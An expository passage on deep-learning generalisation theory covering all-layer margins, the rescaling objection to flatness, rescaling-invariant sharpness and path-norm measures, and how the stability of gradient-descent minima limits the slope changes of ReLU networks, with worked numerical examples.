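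The result depends heavily on a few neurons. Nagarajan and Kolter recomputed the pre-activation term without the half of the neurons in each layer that had the smallest pre-activations, and the term fell to about $100$. This would have made the bound far smaller, but the proof does not allow it. A useful version would have to allow some neurons to switch, as the compression argument does.

### Jacobians between layers

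Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, reach a similar result by changing the loss. Let $z$ be a loss between $0$ and $1$. For every hidden vector and every Jacobian between two layers, define a factor that equals $1$ while its norm is within the range seen in training and falls to $0$ as the norm grows beyond it. The new loss is

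$$\tilde z=1+(z-1)\times(\text{the product of all these factors}).$$

On the training data every factor is $1$, so $\tilde z=z$. Elsewhere $\tilde z$ is at least $z$, so a bound on the expected value of $\tilde z$ also bounds that of $z$. Wherever some norm is much too large, $\tilde z$ is exactly $1$. The new loss is therefore flat in the regions where the network is most sensitive, so its worst-case sensitivity to each layer is a polynomial in the norms measured on the training data. The covering argument of Bartlett and colleagues can then use this polynomial instead of the product of spectral norms.

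The factors in this approach depend on Jacobians, which jump at the boundaries in a ReLU network, so the main theorem requires a smooth activation function. The version for ReLU adds factors that penalise small pre-activations, so the bound again depends on the inverse of the smallest pre-activation.

In residual networks with 10 to 28 layers trained on CIFAR-10, Wei and Ma found that the leading term of their bound was much smaller than the product of spectral norms and scaled well with depth. They also penalised large Jacobians of the margin with respect to hidden layers during training, which reduced the test error from 10.44% to 8.25% without data augmentation and from 5.98% to 5.46% with a low learning rate. These results, each from a single run, suggest that the Jacobians matter for generalisation, but they do not show that the bound is tight.

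### The distance to a mistake in weight space

Later the same year, *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (Wei and Ma, 2019) removed the dependence on pre-activations by changing the definition of the margin. Suppose each layer $i$ adds an error $\delta_i\|\tilde h_{i-1}\|$ to its output, where $\tilde h_{i-1}$ is the layer's already perturbed input. The all-layer margin $m(x,y)$ is the smallest value of $\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2}$ for which the network misclassifies $x$.

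In a fully connected network without biases, the all-layer margin is the distance from the current weights to the nearest weights that misclassify a given example. This is because the smallest weight change that produces the error in layer $i$ has norm $\|\delta_i\|$, by the same construction that turned an input perturbation into a weight perturbation. The all-layer margin therefore measures parameter sensitivity with a separate perturbation for each example.

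For instance, the bias-free neuron $v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ with $v=2$ and $w=1$ outputs $2$ at $x=1$. If a correct prediction requires a positive output, the nearest mistake is at $w=0$, so the all-layer margin is $1$. The gradients give a similar estimate. They are $2$ in $w$ and $1$ in $v$, and dividing the output by the length of this gradient gives $2/\sqrt5\approx0.89$. In a deep network the same first-order estimate is

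$$m(x,y)\approx\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{\sum_i\|h_{i-1}\|^2\,\|J_i\|^2}},$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian from the result of layer $i$ to the output. These are the quantities that appeared in the two previous bounds.

Moving the weights by some distance changes their distance to any fixed set by at most that amount. The all-layer margin therefore has a parameter-Lipschitz constant of $1$ at every depth, and a cover of the weight matrices immediately gives a cover of the margins. The exponential lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues does not apply, because it concerns the output itself. For networks with no training errors, Wei and Ma obtain

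$$R\lesssim\frac{\sum_iC_i}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac1{m(x_j,y_j)^2}}\;\log^2m,$$

plus a small term, where $m$ without arguments is the number of examples and $C_i$ measures the size of layer $i$'s weights. Neurons may switch freely. The bound also averages over the examples, so one example with a small all-layer margin does less damage than in a bound that uses the worst case.

The main drawback of the all-layer margin is that it is probably hard to compute exactly. Wei and Ma give a rigorous lower bound that we can compute, but it requires smooth activations, because the first-order estimate is reliable only if the Jacobians vary slowly.

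The bound can still be far above $1$. In the earlier example of three layers of width 600, each with spectral norm $1$ and squared Frobenius norm $10$, each $C_i$ is about $196$ if the weights are dense. The all-layer margin is at most $1$, since a change of that size can make any layer output zero. With 50,000 examples, the leading term is therefore at least $2.6$ before multiplying by $\log^2m$, which is about $117$. The PAC-Bayes bound with spectral norms gave about $640$ for the same network. Measuring the weights from a fixed reference such as the initialisation can reduce $C_i$.

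The smallest all-layer margin over all allowed perturbations of $x$ accounts for simultaneous changes to the input and to every layer. It gives a bound on the error rate under adversarial attack, by almost the same proof.

Wei and Ma also turned the idea into a training method that perturbs the hidden layers separately for each example, in the direction that raises that example's loss. In single runs with a 16-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the best validation error fell from 4.15% to 3.42%, and from 9.43% to 6.72% when 20% of the training labels were random. Combining the method with adversarial training reduced the error under adversarial attack from 48.75% to 45.94%.

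## Does rescaling the weights make parameter sensitivity meaningless?

The bias-free neuron $v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ with $v=2$ and $w=1$ has an all-layer margin of $1$ at $x=1$. The weights $v=0.2$ and $w=10$ compute the same function, but their all-layer margin is only $0.2$, because a much smaller change brings $v$ to zero. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this rescaling symmetry to raise a general objection to flatness as an explanation of generalisation. Rescaling leaves every prediction unchanged, so it also leaves the generalisation gap unchanged, and a quantity that changes under rescaling therefore cannot determine the gap on its own.

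The neuron $v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx-b)$ with $v=2$, $w=1$ and $b=0.5$ can be rescaled by multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten and dividing $v$ by ten, which gives $w=10$, $b=5$ and $v=0.2$. At $x=1$ the output is still $1$ and the input derivative is still $2$, but the derivatives in $w$, $b$ and $v$ change from $2$, $-2$ and $0.5$ to $0.2$, $-0.2$ and $5$. The sum of their squares rises from $8.25$ to $25.08$. With the single training example $x=y=1$, this sum is also the trace of the Hessian. The table includes two other rescaling factors.

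| Factor | $0.1$ | $1$ | $2.38$ | $10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w,\ b,\ v$ | $0.1,\ 0.05,\ 20$ | $1,\ 0.5,\ 2$ | $2.38,\ 1.19,\ 0.84$ | $10,\ 5,\ 0.2$ |
| Output at $x=1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| Input derivative | $2$ | $2$ | $2$ | $2$ |
| Squared parameter gradient | $800$ | $8.25$ | $2.83$ | $25.08$ |

Input sensitivity is a property of the function a network computes, while raw parameter sensitivity also depends on which weights represent that function. Dinh and colleagues also point out that input sensitivity depends on the units of the input. Measuring a pixel from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the derivative with respect to that pixel by 255, and changing the units of only some inputs can reverse which of two networks is more sensitive. But all networks trained on the same data share these units, whereas their weight scales can differ.

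### How far the objection reaches

The objection applies to several definitions of flatness. Rescaling by $\alpha$ divides the curvature in a neuron's incoming weights by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the curvature in its outgoing weights by $\alpha^2$. At any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, rescaling can therefore make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. Definitions that allow a few steep directions have much the same problem, because in a deep network rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

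Sharpness inside a ball of fixed radius has the same weakness. Rescaling the neuron by $0.05$ gives $w=0.05$, $b=0.025$ and $v=40$. A ball of radius $0.1$ around these weights contains the point $w=b=0$, where the network outputs zero for every input, so the worst loss in the ball is high. Flatness can also be measured by the volume of the connected low-loss region, but that region contains all the rescaled copies of a small neighbourhood, which together have infinite volume, so every minimum is equally flat by this measure.

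However, although rescaling can make any solution arbitrarily sharp, it can't make every solution arbitrarily flat. For the neuron, the squared parameter gradient is $8/\alpha^2+0.25\,\alpha^2$, which never falls below $2\sqrt{8\cdot0.25}=2.83$. Other ways of writing the weights remove this limit. For example, weight normalisation, a common training technique, writes a weight vector as $s\,u/\|u\|$ and trains $s$ and $u$ separately. The length of $u$ has no effect on the function, so increasing it drives the curvature in $u$ towards zero whether the solution is good or bad.

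The generalisation bounds based on weight perturbations also remain valid. If a bound on a trained network's error holds for all weight settings at once, it holds for every rescaled copy of the network. All copies have the same error, so we may use the one that gives the smallest bound. For example, if $W_1$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1$ and $3$ and the output weights are $(2,-1)$, the product of their spectral norms is $6.71$. Dividing the second neuron's incoming weights by three and multiplying its outgoing weight by three reduces the product to $3.61$. Bad scaling can therefore make the bound looser than it needs to be. The rescaling objection is more damaging when raw flatness is used to compare networks.

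### Does training fix the scale?

One reply is that training never produces the badly scaled copies. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, preserves the difference between the squared lengths of each ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

The proof is short. The loss does not change with the rescaling factor, so its derivative with respect to that factor is zero. At a factor of $1$ this gives

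$$w\,\partial_w\hat R+b\,\partial_b\hat R=v\,\partial_v\hat R.$$

Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, so $w^2+b^2$ and $v^2$ change at the same rate and their difference stays constant. This difference is $-2.75$ for the original neuron and $124.96$ for the copy rescaled by ten, so gradient flow from the same initialisation cannot reach both. Common initialisations make the difference between layers small, and gradient flow keeps it small.

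Balanced weights are not necessarily the flattest. The balanced copy of the neuron, with $w^2+b^2=v^2$, has a squared gradient of $4.92$, while the minimum is $2.83$. Balance and flatness are more closely related in matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of two matrices. *On the geometry of flat minima* (Josz, 2025) proves that balanced minima are flat in this setting, but that flat minima need not be balanced. Its definition of flatness is based on the largest variation of the loss around a point.

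Gradient flow also preserves an imbalance that exists at the start. Real training can change it, because the steps are finite. If $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ are the loss gradients in the incoming and outgoing weights, one step of size $\eta$ changes the difference of squared lengths by

$$\eta^2\big(\|g_{\text{in}}\|^2-\|g_{\text{out}}\|^2\big).$$

When the incoming gradient is larger, the incoming weights grow relative to the outgoing ones, which reduces the incoming gradient. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives the corresponding law for SGD, which drifts toward the one rescaled copy where the gradient noise in the two layers is balanced. For the neuron with one training example, the squared gradients are equal at a factor of $2.38$, where both are $1.41$, and this copy is also the flattest. But the drift stops when the network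 fits every example exactly, because all the gradients are then zero.

This reply justifies rough comparisons of raw flatness among networks trained from similar initialisations with similar settings. Changing the initialisation, learning rate or batch size can change both the scale of the weights and the function, and raw flatness does not separate the two effects. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that the conservation law also requires an activation function that commutes with scaling. But with other activations, this kind of rescaling changes the function, so the original objection does not arise in the same form.

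### Perturbations in proportion to the weights

We can also change the measure. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness by letting each weight change in proportion to its own size:

$$\max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\varepsilon\|\le\rho}\hat R(\theta+\varepsilon)-\hat R(\theta),\qquad T_\theta=\mathrm{diag}(|\theta_1|,\dots,|\theta_n|).$$

If rescaling multiplies a weight by ten, it also multiplies the allowed change by ten. Each perturbed network around the original weights therefore has an equivalent one around the rescaled weights, so the two maxima are equal. For the neuron, the relevant derivatives are with respect to relative changes in $w$, $b$ and $v$, so each is the ordinary derivative times the weight. These derivatives are $2$, $-1$ and $1$, respectively, both before and after rescaling.

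The version that Kwon and colleagues use in training is only approximately invariant. For numerical stability, they add a small constant to every entry of $T_\theta$, which gives each weight a minimum allowance regardless of its size. They also consider leaving biases unscaled, because shifting the biases creates a separate problem for sharpness. In the neuron, leaving the bias unscaled makes its derivative $-2$ before rescaling and $-0.2$ after. Their generalisation bound also still contains the squared length of all the weights, which rescaling by ten raises from $5.25$ to $125.04$.

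In their experiment, adaptive sharpness had a rank correlation of $0.64$ with the generalisation gap, compared with $0.17$ for ordinary sharpness. However, in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) did not find a good correlation in more modern settings. Relative flatness also multiplies curvature by the size of the weights, and the earlier paper *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) contains a version for single neurons that stays the same under any linear rescaling.

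Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) point out more generally, in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, that flatness always depends on a metric, a rule for measuring distances between weight settings. Most papers use ordinary Euclidean distance without mentioning it. If we transform the metric together with the weights, flatness does not change. In the example, this means dividing changes in $w$ and $b$ by ten and multiplying changes in $v$ by ten before computing their length, which restores the value $8.25$. This makes the calculation consistent but does not determine which metric to start with, and another choice would have given another number.

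Invariance to rescaling is also a weak requirement. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that rescaling is only one of many ways to change the weights without changing the function. For example, replacing the neuron with two identical copies, each with half the outgoing weight, leaves the function unchanged but reduces the squared length of the relative derivatives from $6$ to $3$. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) notes that the association with generalisation varies even among invariant measures, and therefore treats invariance as necessary but not sufficient.

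### Products of weights along paths

Another option is to measure paths through the network instead of individual weights. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, use the path-lifting $\Phi(\theta)$, a vector with one entry for every path that ends at an output. Each entry is the product of the weights along its path. If the path starts at a hidden neuron instead of an input, the product also includes that neuron's bias. The neuron $v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx-b)$ has two such paths, with entries $vw=2$ and $-vb=-1$. Rescaling multiplies one factor in each product and divides another by the same number, so $\Phi$ does not change.

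As long as the activation pattern stays the same, the output is linear in $\Phi$. For the neuron it is $2x-1$ when the neuron is on. Gonon and colleagues prove a bound that also holds when neurons switch. If no weight has opposite signs in $\theta$ and $\theta'$, then for every input

$$\|f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta')\|_1\le\max(\|x\|_\infty,1)\,\|\Phi(\theta)-\Phi(\theta')\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values and $\|x\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of $x$. Increasing $w$ from $1$ to $1.1$ changes $\Phi$ by $0.2$. At $x=3$ the bound is $0.6$, which is exactly how much the output changes.

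With distances measured in this way, the parameter-Lipschitz constant no longer grows with depth. The growth has moved into the distance itself. For a fully connected network with $L$ layers of width at most $W$, where the absolute incoming weights of every neuron sum to at most $R\ge1$, Gonon and colleagues show that

$$\|\Phi(\theta)-\Phi(\theta')\|_1\le LW^2R^{L-1}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|_\infty.$$

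The condition on signs is necessary. A single neuron can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with weights $1,1$, or $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ with weights $-1,-1$. Both networks have a single path with product $1$, so the distance between them is zero, but their outputs differ at every input except zero. The product does not determine the sign of the incoming weight, which controls when the neuron is on.

The proof moves from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ by changing the logarithm of each weight's magnitude at a constant rate. Because corresponding weights have the same sign, no weight crosses zero on the way, and no path product reverses direction. The neurons switch state at finitely many moments. Between these moments the output is linear in $\Phi$, so the change in $\Phi$ bounds the change in output. Because the path products never reverse, the changes in $\Phi$ over all the intervals add up to exactly $\|\Phi(\theta)-\Phi(\theta')\|_1$.

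Pruning sets weights to zero, so it never reverses a weight's sign, and small gradient steps usually don't either. The theorem covers residual connections and pooling but not attention. A large network has too many paths to list, but a single forward pass computes the path norm $\|\Phi(\theta)\|_1$. For pruning, the distance between the original and the pruned network is the difference between their path norms.

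Gonon and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They removed between 10% and 80% of the weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained. Choosing which weights to remove by their contribution to the path norm gave the same accuracy as the usual method of removing the smallest weights. When they randomly rescaled the trained network before removing weights, the path-based choice stayed the same because it does not depend on the scale, but the usual method removed different weights and its accuracy dropped sharply.

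The inequality helps less with generalisation. It leads to a covering argument, but Gonon and colleagues report that the resulting bound is looser than one they had already derived from the path norm. The sign condition is one thing that loosens the bound, because the argument has to cover each of the $2^p$ sign patterns of $p$ weights separately. In the simplest version this adds $p\log2$ to $\log N$, or about 693,000 for a million weights.

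For a network with one output, the path norm bounds the input-Lipschitz constant when we measure input changes by their largest entry, because each input derivative is a sum of path products over the active paths. Unlike that constant, the path norm can still differ between networks that compute the same function. The earlier pair of neurons with opposite outgoing weights has a path norm of $4$, even though their combined output is always zero.

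### Removing the symmetry before measuring flatness

Miyagawa treats all equivalent copies of a network as a single point. These points form the quotient space, and quotient flatness is the trace of the Hessian of the training loss on that space. The construction can also merge networks that differ only in the order of their hidden neurons, another symmetry that *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Reordering neurons does not change the ordinary Hessian trace, so only rescaling matters here.

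For the squared loss at an interpolating solution, quotient flatness $T_Q$ equals the mean squared gradient of the output on the quotient space. Miyagawa then proves a version of Ma and Ying's inequality between the two gradients:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\|\nabla_xf(x_i)\|^2\le\frac{\|W_1\|^2\,C^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,T_Q.$$

The theorem keeps the assumptions of the original inequality, including that no training input is zero, and adds three more. It excludes degenerate weight settings where the quotient is not smooth. It requires a smooth rule for choosing one representative from each set of equivalent copies near the solution, and $W_1$ is the first layer of that representative. The constant $C$ must also be large enough that the first-layer gradient at every training input is at most $C$ times the quotient gradient.

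In the neuron example, $v$ is positive, so the function equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(px-q)$ with $p=vw=2$ and $q=vb=1$. Every rescaled copy has the same $p$ and $q$. With Euclidean distance in $p$ and $q$, the quotient gradient at $x=1$ is $(1,-1)$ and $T_Q$ is $2$. The representative with $v=1$ has $w=2$ and a derivative of $1$ in $w$, so the smallest possible $C$ is $1/\sqrt2$. The bound is $4\cdot\tfrac12\cdot2=4$, which equals the squared input derivative.

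Removing the symmetry repairs the inequality, but the value of $T_Q$ still depends on the chosen metric. Doubling all distances on the quotient divides $T_Q$ by four and multiplies $C^2$ by four. The bound stays the same, but the same function could have different flatness values in two papers that use different metrics.

The stability limit of $2B/\eta$ on the ordinary trace also holds for $T_Q$. To check this, Miyagawa trained a two-layer ReLU network with 10 neurons and evaluated the stability condition for combinations of nine learning rates and three batch sizes. All 11 settings that met the condition satisfied the bound. The theorem guarantees this, so the experiment mainly checks the calculation. It does not test the bound on input gradients.

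### The flattest of all rescaled copies

We can also assign each function the smallest Hessian trace that rescaling allows, which was $2.83$ for the neuron, instead of choosing a metric on the quotient. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, ask whether this minimum separates solutions that generalise from those that don't. They study two-layer networks without biases, $f(x)=\sum_ja_j\,\sigma(\theta_j\cdot x)$, with standard Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions. The labels come from a multi-index model, so they depend on only a few directions of the input.

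With ReLU, the minimum has a simple form. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of length $1$ and outgoing weight $a$. It is on for half of the inputs, so after rescaling by $\alpha$ the mean squared gradients are about $da^2/(2\alpha^2)$ in the incoming weights and $\alpha^2/2$ in the outgoing weight. Their sum is smallest at $\alpha^2=\sqrt d\,|a|$, where it equals $\sqrt d\,|a|$. For the whole network, the smallest trace is therefore about $\sqrt d\sum_j|a_j|$. Minimising the trace, a measure of curvature, over rescalings thus gives a norm of the weights similar to the path norm.

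Their first result concerns interpolating solutions whose incoming weights are nearly perpendicular to the directions that determine the labels. These solutions have a large expected loss. For ReLU networks trained on $m=d$ examples, their trace is at least of order $\sqrt{dm}$, while the lower limit for all interpolating solutions is of order $\sqrt d$. Neurons that do not respond to the relevant directions have activations almost unrelated to the labels, so fitting the labels requires large outgoing weights, and the trace stays large however the weights are rescaled.

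The second result is that the flattest interpolating solutions do generalise if the labels are almost exactly a sum of functions of single directions that a two-layer network can represent, and contain almost no noise. For 500 examples and 5,000 neurons, the standard deviation of the noise must be below about $0.0006$, up to constants, for labels of order $1$. This is a severe restriction, since overfitting usually means fitting noise. Vardhan and colleagues explain that with more noise, every interpolating solution becomes as sharp as those that generalise badly, so sharpness no longer distinguishes between them.

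Another limitation they list is that each result holds with high probability for a single network, not for all the flattest networks at once. A trained network is selected using the same data, so a guarantee for it requires the stronger, uniform result. They also do not provide an algorithm that reaches the flattest solutions.

In their experiments, Vardhan and colleagues drew 5,000 random incoming weight vectors with a prescribed correlation to the true directions, instead of training them, and then computed the outgoing weights that fit 500 examples with the smallest trace. They repeated this for 25 levels of correlation. When the labels were a sum of functions of five directions, the flattest solution generalised for every activation they tried. When the labels depended on one direction through a ReLU, the flattest ReLU network did not generalise, even without noise. Vardhan and colleagues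 attribute this to highly similar activations across neurons, which violate an assumption of the theory. The flattest solution also failed to generalise on a more complicated target that a two-layer network cannot approximate well.

*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows theoretically that, for some other data, some of the flattest two-layer ReLU networks do not generalise. Minimising over rescalings does not exclude these networks, because they are the flattest of all solutions. Vardhan and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the inputs, whose coordinates in that counterexample are all $1$ or $-1$. They also say that the counterexample's proof requires every training input to be a corner of the training set's convex hull, and that Gaussian inputs do not satisfy this when $m=d$. But $d$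 Gaussian points in $d$ dimensions are almost surely all corners of their convex hull, so this condition cannot explain why the results differ.

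## Do flat minima of ReLU networks generalise?

For two-layer ReLU networks with one input and the squared loss, flat minima generalise, at least away from the edges of the data. With many inputs, the number of examples needed to generalise can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. "Flat" here means flat enough for gradient descent to stay at the minimum. This is a weaker condition than being the flattest of all solutions, the case Vardhan and colleagues studied.

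### The step size limits the curvature

Near a minimum, the training loss is approximately quadratic. Suppose the weights are displaced by $u$ along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue $\lambda$. The gradient there is $\lambda u$, so one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the displacement from $u$ to $(1-\eta\lambda)u$. The displacement grows if $\lambda>2/\eta$, which is $20$ for $\eta=0.1$. At $\lambda=25$, each step multiplies the displacement by $-1.5$, so the weights jump back and forth across the minimum and move further away each time. At $\lambda=15$, the factor is $-0.5$ and the weights converge to the minimum.

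A minimum is therefore stable only if the largest Hessian eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is at most $2/\eta$. The same limit applies to SGD, because its average step equals a step of gradient descent. In experiments from 2020, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that $\lambda_{\max}$ tends to rise during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. They named this regime the edge of stability.

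### From curvature to changes of slope

A ReLU network with one input computes $f(x)=\sum_k v_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_kx-b_k)+\beta$. Each neuron creates a kink at $b_k/w_k$, where the slope of $f$ changes by $|v_kw_k|$. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) showed that the limit on $\lambda_{\max}$ also limits these changes of slope.

When the training loss is half the mean squared error, the Hessian at an interpolating solution is again the average of $a_ia_i^\top$, where $a_i$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at training input $x_i$. For any unit vector $q$, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is at least the average of $(q\cdot a_i)^2$, which is at least the square of the average of $q\cdot a_i$. Choosing $q$ along the average gradient $\bar a$ gives $\lambda_{\max}\ge\|\bar a\|^2$.

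The output bias $\beta$ contributes $1$ to $\|\bar a\|^2$. For neuron $k$, let $P_k$ be the share of training inputs that switch it on, $r_k$ the average distance of those inputs from the kink, and $c_k$ their average value. The entries of $\bar a$ for $v_k$, $w_k$ and $b_k$ have magnitudes $|w_k|P_kr_k$, $|v_k|P_k|c_k|$ and $|v_k|P_k$. Since $s^2+t^2\ge2st$ for any two numbers,

$$\lambda_{\max}\ \ge\ 1+2\sum_k|v_kw_k|\,g_k,\qquad g_k=P_k^2\,r_k\sqrt{1+c_k^2}.$$

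At a stable minimum the left-hand side is at most $2/\eta$, so

$$\sum_k|v_kw_k|\,g_k\ \le\ \frac1\eta-\frac12.$$

Rescaling a neuron changes neither its kink nor $|v_kw_k|$, so the rescaling objection does not affect this inequality. For the neuron with $v=2$, $w=1$, $b=0.5$ and the single training input $x=1$, we have $P=1$, $r=0.5$ and $c=1$. Twice its weighted slope change is $2.83$, which is also the smallest squared gradient that rescaling can produce.

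Mulayoff and colleagues state the result in terms of the function alone:

$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\le\frac1\eta-\frac12.$$

The second derivative $f''$ is zero except at the kinks, so the integral is a weighted sum of slope changes. A neuron with its kink at $x$ can face either direction, and each direction gives a value of $g_k$. The weight $g(x)$ is the smaller of these two values. Reversing the neuron's direction changes the function only by a straight line, so it does not affect the kink.

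For training inputs spread evenly over $[-1,1]$ and $\eta=0.1$, the limits on a single kink are as follows.

| Position of the kink | $0$ | $0.5$ | $0.9$ | $1$ or beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $g$ | $0.14$ | $0.020$ | $0.00017$ | $0$ |
| Largest possible change of slope | $68$ | $486$ | $55{,}000$ | no limit |

A neuron that few training inputs activate contributes to the gradients of few examples, so it adds little curvature even if its weights are large, and stability hardly restricts them. The factor $P_k^2$ makes this effect strong.

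In one experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues tripled the step size when gradient descent was close to a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different minimum, where the network's function was smoother.

### Noisy labels with one input

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied noisy labels in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*. Suppose $m$ inputs are evenly spaced, the true function is zero and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. Neighbouring inputs are about $1/m$ apart, so a function that fits every label needs slopes of order $\sigma m$ between them. Most of the $m$ inputs are points where the slope changes, and the weighted total of these changes is of order $\sigma m^2$. Gradient descent can therefore settle at an interpolating solution only if the learning rate $\eta$ is at most of order $1/(\sigma m^2)$. For 1,000 examples and $\sigma=1$,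 this limit is about one millionth, however many neurons the network has.

With a larger step size, a stable solution must leave some training error, and the Hessian then has a second term that depends on this error. For inputs in $[-x_{\max},x_{\max}]$ with $x_{\max}\ge1$, the output's second derivative along any unit direction in weight space is at most $2x_{\max}$. Qiao and colleagues use this to show that the limit on the weighted slope changes rises only to

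$$\frac1\eta-\frac12+x_{\max}\sqrt{2\hat R},$$

where $\hat R$ is the training loss.

On any interval where $g$ is at least some positive constant, the total change of slope is bounded, and a generalisation bound follows. Bounding the total change of slope restricts functions more than bounding the slope itself, so the logarithm of the covering number grows like $\epsilon^{-1/2}$, compared with $\epsilon^{-1}$ for Lipschitz functions on an interval. The generalisation gap is then at most of order $\epsilon+\epsilon^{-1/4}m^{-1/2}$, and minimising this over $\epsilon$ gives $m^{-2/5}$, up to logarithmic factors.

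The number of neurons does not appear in this rate. For evenly distributed inputs, the interval can cover the middle two-thirds of the range. The theorem gives no guarantee nearer the ends, where kinks add almost nothing to the sharpness.

The mean squared distance from the true function falls like $m^{-4/5}$ on the same interval under further conditions, mainly that the network fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does. No method can improve on this rate for functions with a bounded total change of slope, and methods whose predictions are linear in the labels, such as kernel regression, cannot do better than $m^{-2/3}$. Larger steps strengthen the guarantee only up to a point, because a very large $\eta$ also excludes functions close to the true one.

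### Many inputs

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) extends the inequality to networks with $d$ inputs. Each neuron then creates a crease along a hyperplane, and the slope across the crease changes by $|v_k|\,\|w_k\|$. The Laplacian, which is the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate, replaces $f''$. The weight has the same form, but $c_k$ is now the average input vector on the neuron's active side.

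*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) works this out for inputs drawn uniformly from the unit ball. A crease at distance $t$ from the centre cuts off a cap containing a share of the inputs of order $(1-t)^{(d+1)/2}$. Squaring this share and multiplying by the average distance of those inputs from the crease gives a weight of order $(1-t)^{d+2}$. At $t=0.9$, $(1-t)^{d+2}$ is $10^{-3}$ for $d=1$ and $10^{-12}$ for $d=10$.

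In high dimension we also cannot ignore the region near the edge. For $d=10$, about 65% of the inputs lie in the outer tenth of the radius.

Liang and colleagues bound the gap over the whole ball by treating its two parts separately. In an outer shell of thickness $\epsilon$ they assume the worst, which adds an error proportional to the shell's share of the data. Inside the shell, every weight is at least of order $\epsilon^{d+2}$, so stability bounds the unweighted slope changes and standard results apply. The best choice of $\epsilon$ gives a generalisation gap of at most order

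$$m^{-1/(2d+2)},$$

up to logarithms and a constant that depends on $d$. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many examples for $d=1$ and 4.2 million times as many for $d=10$.

A better proof could not remove the exponential dependence on $d$. Liang and colleagues show that any method of estimating the expected loss from the data can have an error of order $m^{-2/(d+1)}$ for some stable network. This exponent is four times as large as the one in the upper bound, so the true rate is still uncertain. But even at the faster rate, halving the error for $d=100$ takes about $10^{15}$ times as many examples.

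### Building functions from cheap neurons

The lower bound comes from neurons that are active only near the surface of the ball. For a unit vector $u$, the neuron

$$\frac1{\epsilon^2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(u\cdot x-(1-\epsilon^2)\big)$$

is on only in a cap of height $\epsilon^2$ and rises to $1$ at $u$. Its slope is $1/\epsilon^2$ and its weight is of order $\epsilon^{2(d+2)}$, so its weighted slope change is only of order $\epsilon^{2d+2}$.

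About $\epsilon^{-(d-1)}$ such caps fit on the sphere without overlapping. Each neuron can have a positive or negative sign, and every combination of signs gives a different function. The neurons' weighted slope changes add up to order $\epsilon^{d+3}$. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $d=10$, ignoring constants, there are a billion caps and the total is $10^{-13}$. Stability therefore does not restrict the choice of signs.

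A learner can infer the signs only from the data. Each cap contains a share of the inputs of order $\epsilon^{d+1}$, so if $\epsilon$ is about $m^{-1/(d+1)}$, a typical cap contains about one training example, and a single noisy label does not reliably determine the sign. All the caps together contain a share of order $\epsilon^2$, so the resulting squared error is of order $m^{-2/(d+1)}$.

Gradient descent finds similar solutions in practice. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 neurons on 512 examples with ten inputs, a linear true function and noise of variance $1$. With $\eta=0.9$, $\lambda_{\max}$ oscillated around the stability limit of $2.2$. The neurons kept large weights, but each was active on at most about 10% of the data, a pattern Liang and colleagues call "neural shattering". At the training inputs, the network's mean squared distance from the true function was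 $1.105$, about the same as the noise variance, so the network had largely memorised the noise.

With a step size of $0.01$ and weight decay, which penalises the squared length of the weights, the error was $0.055$. Always predicting zero would give an error of about $0.083$ for this true function, so the first network was far worse than predicting zero and the second was moderately better. The two runs differ in both step size and weight decay, so they do not isolate the effect of either.

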